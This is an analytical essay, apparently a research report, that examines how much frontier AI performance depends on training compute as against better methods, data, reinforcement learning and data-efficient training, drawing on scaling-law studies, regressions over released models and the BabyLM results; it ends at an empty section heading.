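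The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part. The Transformer's exponent agrees with the one from another study that used similar data, but there is very little research on how LSTMs scale. Small models are also hard to compare fairly, because their results depend heavily on *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose before training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not fit a reliable scaling law after trying 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to fit an accurate one. Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in their scaling experiments, trying eight values at each size, so an LSTM with better settings might have scaled better.

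Even if the extrapolation is right, "small" in this study means far less compute than a low-budget AI company uses. At 35% utilization, one H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about half a minute. The 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would cost about $21,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used some 250 times as much compute. Every developer that people cite as evidence for cheap frontier AI already uses enough compute to get an enormous gain from the Transformer.

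Very large runs still have an advantage over large ones. The $686 million developer has about 43 times the compute of the $16 million one. If another improvement were as scale-dependent as the Transformer, the fitted exponents imply that the richer developer would gain about four times as much from it as the poorer one. That would add a lot to the poorer developer's delay. But the Transformer was exceptional, and most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested would give the two developers about the same gain.

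Mixture-of-experts is probably more scale-dependent than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. *Towards Greater Leverage* predicts a gain of more than 7-fold over a dense model at 10²² FLOP when 3.1% of the model is active, and the gain grows with compute. One reader of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong post announcing the Gundlach study, cites other experiments that suggest a 3-fold gain with 1/8 of the model active and a 6-fold gain with 1/32 active. These figures support scale-dependence, but they hardly show that poorer developers miss out, because a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $16,000 and DeepSeek already uses mixture-of-experts in its models.

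### Gains from better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may have mattered more than model design for small runs. The closest thing to a replication is Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026. It combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Here too, the joint gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. It was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with a product of 44.

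This is encouraging for poorer developers because anyone can download the newer text collections. Better data may even help small models most, since they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can absorb more of it, and needs so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank and eventually disappeared as compute grew. However, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP costs about $16, so the podcast's experiment can't show how large the data gain is for a company that spends millions.

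Recent progress is also hard to attribute to methods that need ever larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

Post-training could favour large developers again. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one, so it may work badly below a certain scale. Forethought thinks this is likely but found no study that measures how the gain varies with compute.

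### From small experiments to large runs

Developers with little compute can copy a method that someone else has already shown to work at scale. To find their own, they have to rely on small experiments, which can make a method look better or worse than it would be at scale.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call improvements "compute-independent" if they help at every scale and "compute-dependent" if they help mainly in large runs. They tested five improvements on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the change wasted compute.

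| Change | Expected type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting access to chips can slow progress but not stop it, since some methods work with little compute. Their results only partly support this distinction between methods that depend on large amounts of compute and methods that don't. The two compute-dependent changes improved with model size, but neither produced a net gain. The supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their value when the model roughly doubled in size, which would make them more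 useful to small developers than to large ones.

The figures are also uncertain. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.418 against 3.542), which should mean a gain above 1 by the study's own definition. All the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, but full training of the larger model takes about 600,000. Counting FLOP also misses some real savings. FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory, cut the larger model's training time by a third.

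Studies of optimizers also find that gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) covers ten optimizers, including some that others had claimed were up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. With careful tuning, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models of 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two optimizers that could beat AdamW in small models trained on large batches lost their advantage at 720 million parameters. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

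Some of the fading may come from poor tuning. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work in which Muon, one of the optimizers Ma tested, gave a 40% efficiency gain across scales once researchers properly adjusted its settings for each size.

Their own method saves a larger share of compute at larger scales. They start training with a shallow model and add layers partway through, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth only later. This cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second result came from a run eight times larger than any they had used to fit their scaling law, and it matched the law's prediction. That run would cost about $1,900 at the rates used above, so a university and a small company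 could find and test a scale-dependent improvement on a modest budget.

Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If that projection holds, a developer with 8,000 times as much compute gets a gain only 1.5 times as large. At the same rate of growth, the gains of the $16 million and $686 million developers would differ by less than 20%. This method would therefore add far less to the follower's delay than another change like the Transformer would.

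Lourie and colleagues are also hopeful that research can be cheap if researchers tune their small models thoroughly. Larger models are trained on more text, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Using the compute of a handful of such billion-parameter runs, they worked out where a Transformer's normalization layers should go, a question that had taken the field years to settle. But their scaling laws were reliable only up to about ten times the size of the models used to fit them. Beyond that, small errors grew until the forecasts mostly reflected noise, so someone still has to pay for larger tests.

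Their approach also doesn't work for research on data, because it relies on models with equal loss having equal abilities, which is true only when the models train on the same data. Developers with little compute can use better public datasets, but they can't find out as reliably, and with as little compute, which new data would improve a large model.

Developers with more money can run all these small experiments too, and many more of them. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that richer developers may be better placed to discover even the methods that work at every scale, because they can test more ideas and automate the search.

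## How much of the best models' performance comes from scale

Small experiments can't show how much of a frontier model's performance comes from the size of its training run. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates this from released models, and attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. If this is right, a developer with far less compute than the leaders has little chance of matching them through skill. The percentage depends on some doubtful inputs, but the study also measures the effect of compute more directly, and that result is more reliable.

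### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly open-weight models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected it for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

**ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε**

- y is the score. The left side is its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is 0 at a score of 50%.
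- β₀ is a constant.
- C is the training compute, and β_c is what a tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds.
- δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and stands for progress that all developers share.
- ν depends on the developer. This is the "secret sauce".
- ε is whatever remains, which is particular to the model.

The fitted value of β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2. That raises a score of 50% to about 69%, or one of 80% to about 90%. Dividing any of the other terms by β_c and raising 10 to the result gives its compute-equivalent gain. The term for shared progress between the first and last periods is 0.69, which is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or a little over threefold a year. Oddly, all of this progress came between the first and second periods.

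Differences between developers are larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even among models from one developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of the developer estimates are very imprecise. OpenAI's is about 10, but the reported standard error gives a range from 0.2 to about 550.

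Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer 14%, while 47% remains unexplained. The 80% to 90% figure applies only to the best models and comes from comparing the top model in the first period with the top model in the last. A second comparison tracks the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
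|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²³·⁹ to 10²⁷·⁶ | 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ |
| Log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, compute grew about 5,000-fold, enough by itself to account for more than the whole improvement. In the second, compute fell 50-fold with no loss in performance, or close to 8,000-fold if small developers are included.

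### How solid is "80% to 90%"?

The share of a model's performance that comes from compute depends on the chosen baseline, because log-odds have no natural zero point. The published shares, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, match a calculation that counts compute's contribution from a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a training run that would cost less than $2 today. Starting from 10²² FLOP instead gives 52% and 81%. The changes in the table don't depend on this choice, because they compare one real model with another.

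The study's results depend on how much compute each model used, which OpenAI has not disclosed for GPT-4.5. The study's figure for that model, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from a website's estimates. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization, that run would have cost $6.4 billion, more than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's entire R&D compute spending in 2024. Hugging Face's estimate for GPT-4.5 was $334 million, which would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same price and utilization. If GPT-4.5 used that much compute and β_c is unchanged, compute contributes 1.9 of the 2.5, or about three-quarters.

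The starting point also exaggerates the growth in compute. The comparison begins with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model much weaker than GPT-4, which was already available in the first period. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an analysis of scaling trends, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Much of the 5,000-fold increase therefore comes from comparing an open model with a closed one, and from what is probably an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

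Because the estimates for closed models are uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those models. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model, with a score of 73.2%, and they report that compute is still the largest contributor. But they put V3's compute at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, about 19 times the standard estimate, apparently because they counted all of its parameters instead of only the active ones. V3's pretraining took about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B's. With that correction, compute contributes about 0.5 of a 1.8-point rise in log-odds, or roughly a quarter. The same mistake would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which may be why its factor is only 2.3.

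These corrections keep β_c at 0.79, though correcting the data would change it somewhat. Other weaknesses affect β_c itself, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- Whitfill's selection bias applies here too. If better methods go with bigger runs, it overstates the role of scale.
- Random errors in the compute estimates flatten the fitted slope and understate it.
- The compute of teacher models goes uncounted, which makes the student look efficient and understates the role of scale. Mertens and colleagues themselves list teacher models among the things a developer's secret sauce may contain.
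- The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. Adding them makes progress at the frontier depend less on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out.
- MMLU-Pro is one test of academic subjects. On a set of competition mathematics problems, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between models from the same developer widened from 41-fold to 186-fold. Compute still explained about three-quarters of the best scores there, by the same method of calculating shares.

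The errors whose size can be estimated all inflate compute's share of performance at the frontier, some by a lot. A share between a quarter and three-quarters would be easier to defend than 80% to 90%, and the share depends heavily on which two models are compared.

### What a tenfold cut in compute costs

The slope is more useful than the share because it shows roughly how much worse a model gets when its developer has less compute and everything else stays the same. The main estimate of the slope is 0.79, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.2. At 0.79, cutting compute tenfold would lower a score of 80% to about 64%. Among the larger models of major developers, the group that includes the frontier, the slope was 0.47, and the same cut would lower the score to about 71%.

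Across Meta's Llama families, ten times the compute corresponded to a gain of 0.39 units on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, or about eight months of progress at the frontier.

The other comparison uses GPT-4.5. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and they probably shared much of their method. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used them to predict the gain from a tenfold increase in scale over GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, which is about seven months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best models.

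Seven or eight months is a serious disadvantage for a developer trying to lead, but small enough for good methods to overcome. OpenAI discovered this from the other side. Epoch AI's Josh You believes the company considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

### Why small models gained so much more than small experiments

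The 50-fold and 8,000-fold reductions are compatible with the ablation study by Gundlach and colleagues, in which no single change to a small Transformer gave even a twofold gain, because "small" refers to very different sizes in the two studies. Minitron 4B took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much as the largest Transformer in the ablation study's scaling experiments. At Minitron 4B's scale, a developer already gets large gains from mixture-of-experts and other methods that work better with more compute.

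The two studies also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues changed the model's design and training settings, held the data fixed, and measured loss. Mertens and colleagues compared finished models by benchmark score, so their factors include the effects of better training text, fine-tuning for the kind of question on the test, and help from larger models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, better data alone gave a 12-fold gain. Minitron is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model, and the 50-fold reduction excludes the larger model's training.

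Finally, the reductions, like the estimate of sixtyfold a year, are based on the lowest compute on record, which favours unusually efficient models and models whose compute was underestimated. The record falls further as the search includes more developers, which probably explains part of the jump from 50-fold to 8,000-fold. An ablation measures the typical effect of one change, so it gives a smaller number even when both figures are correct.

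The large reductions are also for a score of only 15%, on a test where the best model in the sample scored 84.6%. They are evidence that modest abilities now take very little compute to reach. Mertens and colleagues found some sign that later models gained more from each tenfold increase in compute than earlier ones, as they would if the newer methods worked better at larger scale, but the difference was smaller than its standard error.

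### Do some abilities appear only at scale?

An average score could hide abilities that smaller models lack. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, quotes their definition. In their tests, models performed at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

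If abilities appear this suddenly as models grow, developers with little compute can't tell from their own models which abilities a larger one would have. But van Duijn and colleagues recount that Rylan Schaeffer's team argued in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly right answer. When Schaeffer's team switched to measures that give partial credit, the jumps became smooth curves.

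Suppose the answer in the addition example has four digits and the model gets each one right independently. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fourth power. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% of digits correct. Accuracy per digit rose faster per doubling in model size between the first two models than between the last two, where the apparent jump is.

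Someone who needs correct sums still can't use the smaller models. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. A model that gets 97% of steps right finishes a 100-step task without error about 5% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right does so about 90% of the time. A cheap model can therefore be close to an expensive one on short questions and useless for long tasks that the expensive one does well. This can happen even if models improve gradually, provided that small errors spoil the result and the model can't notice and correct them.

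*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises research in which models' abilities followed pretraining loss more closely than parameter count, and apparent jumps in ability often came when loss fell below a threshold. One study it cites compared 31 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of about −0.95 between scores and a measure closely related to loss. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained in different ways, all fell on a single curve of benchmark performance against loss. For tests that smaller models fail almost completely, such as school mathematics and programming, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which rose before the model could answer correctly.

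If the threshold is a level of loss, a developer can also reach it with better data or methods, without training the largest model. But a low threshold could still be very expensive to reach. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.9 would raise the minimum compute about 85-fold. Loss is also an unreliable guide to performance on tasks unlike the training text. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the relationship between loss and performance can break down completely on such tasks.

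### Reinforcement learning as another kind of scale

Loss thresholds describe base models, so they miss what reinforcement learning adds, such as o3's lead over GPT-4o. Kaplan compared those two with other OpenAI models on pretraining loss and on Anthropic's capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
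| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Reinforcement learning raised o3's score above GPT-4o's by more than twice as many points as a much larger pretraining run raised GPT-4.5's. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though its final training run was probably smaller.

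Among open-weight models, about half of recent progress came from something other than better base models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed pretraining loss, capability rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall. Scale explains only part of the other half, because better data and methods also lower loss. Ivanov says the figure may not carry over to closed models.

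Reinforcement learning takes compute too, and researchers have begun to work out what more of it buys. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to the share of problems that a model solves:

**R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Loss also approaches a limit in pretraining, but here the ceiling depends on the recipe, so a poor recipe can stop improving long before a good one.

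A developer with little compute could easily choose the wrong recipe. In this invented example, both recipes start at 40% and have a B of 1. The quick one reaches half of its possible gain after 1,000 GPU-hours but has a ceiling of 65%. The slow one needs 10,000 GPU-hours to reach half of its gain but has a ceiling of 80%.

| GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
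| 1,000 | $2,000 | 52.5% | 43.6% |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 62.7% | 60.0% |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | 64.8% | 76.4% |
| 1,000,000 | $2 million | 65.0% | 79.6% |

Khatri and colleagues got stable fits only by ignoring roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most runs with limited compute end before the ceiling becomes apparent. Over the range those runs cover, a simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount, fits just as well. In mathematics, forecasts from either formula were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. A small developer can't use results like these to forecast a run a hundred times larger.

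For a while, reinforcement learning favoured developers with small budgets because even the leading developers used little of it. Until about September 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training compute, according to Epoch AI. The training stages specific to R1 made up only 5% of the cost of building it from scratch. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and each further increase would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs.

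OpenAI seems to have gone back to improving its pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. As with the rest of OpenAI's loss record, it is unclear how much of this drop came from bigger runs.

Anthropic's training runs are smaller than many people assumed. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reported a December 2026 statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, often far less. At the rates used above, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. It is only about ten times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

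The leaders' advantage in compute is much larger than this suggests, because they also use compute to find out what to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model got smaller that year.

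## How much text a capable model has to be trained on

A developer short of compute could train on less text as well as use a smaller model. The developers of the leading open models have good reason to save compute, but so far they haven't found that a small amount of well-chosen text can replace trillions of tokens, as some people argue it can.

### What recent open models used

DeepSeek used more than twice as much text for V4 as for V3. Moonshot trained its K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Lesser-known developers also train on trillions of tokens. The table includes three South Korean models, from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), and the largest of six models from a university in Abu Dhabi, from *K2-Horizon* (2026).

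| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion |
| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | 10 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 15.1 trillion |

These counts aren't strictly comparable. Each Motif 3 token covers more text than most, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers. Some of the text is also synthetic, including about 10 trillion tokens in the K2-Horizon data. A model with 30 billion active parameters would need at least 6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate that much text, more than a quarter of the compute used to pretrain the 375B model.

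Training a smaller model on more text can take less compute than training a larger one on less text. V4-Flash has about a third of V3's active parameters, and its pretraining took about a quarter less compute despite using twice the text. Yet its base model beat V3.2's, a later version of V3, on most of the tests in *DeepSeek-V4*. Better methods and data account for some of the improvement. Extra text can't fully make up for a model's small size. On a test of short factual questions, Flash's base model scored 30% and the larger Pro's scored 55%, though they had trained on almost the same amount of text.

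### Trading text for compute

A developer with too little text can partly compensate by training a larger model. In the Chinchilla formula, this works until the penalty for finite data is so large that no model size can reach the target loss. The table uses the corrected constants to show the model size needed to reach a loss of 1.955 as the amount of text shrinks.

| Tokens | Parameters needed | Compute (FLOP) |
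|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 242 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 500 billion | 1.45 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Below about 266 billion | No size is enough | – |

Training on half as much text takes only about 20% more compute. Training on a quarter of the original amount takes 3.6 times the compute and produces a model that costs over 14 times as much to run.

This calculation assumes that the model sees each token once, but it can also go over the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023. Their rule of thumb, as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises it, is that repeating text for up to about four passes, or *epochs*, does almost no harm. Further passes bring worthwhile gains until about the 16th, and the gains end at about 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026)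 explains that they replaced the token count in the scaling law with an "effective" amount of data:

**D_eff = U × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−R/k)))**

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and k sets how slowly repeats lose their value. With k at 15, close to the fitted value, four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. For 16 passes the figure is 10.5 times, and for 40 passes it is 14.9 times. It can never exceed 16 times, though the developer pays for every pass.

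Too many passes over the same text can even make a model worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss on new text eventually rises because the model *overfits*, meaning it memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but left most such runs out when fitting their formula.

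Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With the usual training recipe, the loss got no lower than 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised *weight decay*, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and discourages memorising, to as much as 32 times its usual strength. With this change, performance kept improving as models got larger. They also tried *ensembles*, which average the predictions of several separately trained models.

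The best ensemble tested, made up of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. A larger reported gain, 5.17 times, is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

The ensemble took a lot of compute. Under Kim and colleagues' rule for setting up ensembles, each model made 16 passes over the text, which comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for all five. With plenty of text, the same compute could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 21 billion new tokens, about a hundred times as much text. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.5 for that model, whereas Kim and colleagues estimate that their method could never get below 3.17 with 200 million tokens. The two losses are for different texts, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

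Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size, which kept 83% of the improvement. Distillation can therefore reduce the compute needed to run the result, but the ensemble still has to be trained first.

They also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency when they trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But the comparison favours the ensemble, because the model trained on more text kept its original settings. Smaller batches alone had raised the score of a single 4-billion-token model from 30.6% to 34.5%.

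A later method gives a smaller gain but doesn't make the model more expensive to run. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random parts of the text during training and estimated that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. They borrowed the idea from *diffusion* language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which diffusion models learned substantially more from each unique token than ordinary models did when training repeated a limited amount of text many times.

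### Better text instead of more text

Microsoft's *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) makes the best-known claim that data quality can replace quantity. It describes phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs. The main training set had only about 7 billion tokens, and Microsoft made about eight passes over it. Most of it was existing code filtered for educational value, and the rest was textbooks written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Microsoft then trained the model further on exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. phi-1 solved 51% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, and beat much larger models trained on far more code.

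Critics objected that some of this text came from a larger model, whose own training had taken far more data. They also suspected that the exercises resembled the test. Microsoft removed the exercises most similar to HumanEval problems, more than 40% of the total, and the retrained model still beat a larger competitor. That is good evidence against simple copying. But HumanEval tests short Python functions, so the exercises were still ideal preparation for it, and phi-1 could do little else. Microsoft later used a much larger dataset, of about 10 trillion tokens, to train phi-4, released in 2024.

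Developers still filter their text heavily. Solar Open 2's developer reduced a pool of 20 trillion tokens to a mixture of 10 trillion, and the model is competitive with the strongest open models of similar size on English benchmarks. Measuring how much the filtering contributed would require comparing the model with one trained on the whole pool. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment compared text collections directly, but only in very small training runs.

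Filtering may matter less in larger runs, as it did in the study that Forethought cites. *K2-Horizon* chose its mixture of text by predicting benchmark scores at full scale instead of using small experiments, and ended up with a lot of web text. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated web pages but still kept more than 32 trillion tokens for V4.

Metis-1.6 is a recent attempt to build a general model with much less text. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes it as a bet that better data and methods can achieve what extra parameters cannot, at a fraction of the cost. The model was trained on 1.02 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of the median for the comparison models with disclosed figures. About a fifth of those tokens were for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The model also processes every token twice, which uses extra compute per token.

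The stronger of its two versions came second of 30 models in mathematics, with 67.5% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for American school students. But it is weak at programming, following instructions and handling long texts. Across 40 benchmarks it averaged 52.9, within a point of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Vollmer says it was never meant to compete with frontier models. The result supports the idea that training on much less text can produce a model that is good at a particular subject, as it did with phi-1, but not one that is good at everything.

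### What 10 to 100 million words can teach

Researchers have tested training on much less text in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers now also limit training to about ten passes over the text. In 2024, extra passes had improved results, giving teams with more compute an advantage.

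A model can learn much of English grammar from relatively little text. The usual test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and a model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from across the competition and related research. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and guessing gives 50%. A model with the older GPT-2 design scored only 75% with 100 million words, so GPT-BERT's better method more than made up for having a tenth of the text. But a third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that another language model wrote.

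The same models do badly on rarer kinds of sentence. GPT-2 models barely beat chance at judging how to form questions, whether they were trained on 10 million words or 50 million. They also learn little about the world. EWoK tests basic knowledge of how things and people behave. In September 2026 the highest score among models trained on up to 100 million words was 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

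These models also can't reliably learn a task from instructions or examples in a prompt, which any assistant needs to do. Charpentier and colleagues tried to test them this way and concluded that the models had too little training data. They cite research in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after a model had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than the rules allow even when repeated text is counted.

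### The comparison with children

Children acquire adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing around 50 million words, according to research that Bazin and colleagues cite. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a lower estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year. V4-Pro was trained on 25 trillion words, at about three-quarters of a word per token. That is 500,000 times the 50 million words in the first estimate. An adult who read 50,000 words a day for 30 years would read about 550 million.

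People can learn a language, and even become experts in a subject, from far less text than current models use, so data-efficient learning is possible. This doesn't mean anyone knows how to build a machine that does it. BabyLM models can be trained on twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, with ten passes over the text, and still do worse than people on grammar.

Children also learn from what they see and touch and from how other people respond to them. They may be born with some knowledge of how language works, though linguists disagree. Adding pictures hasn't closed the gap, since BabyLM models trained on images and text have mostly done worse than those trained on text alone. Training on speech to children instead of Wikipedia makes no consistent difference, which Bazin and colleagues take as a sign that the models learn differently from children.

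The comparison is even weaker evidence about compute, because a child's brain works on those 50 million words for five years, which may not be a small amount of computation.

### Saving text and compute together

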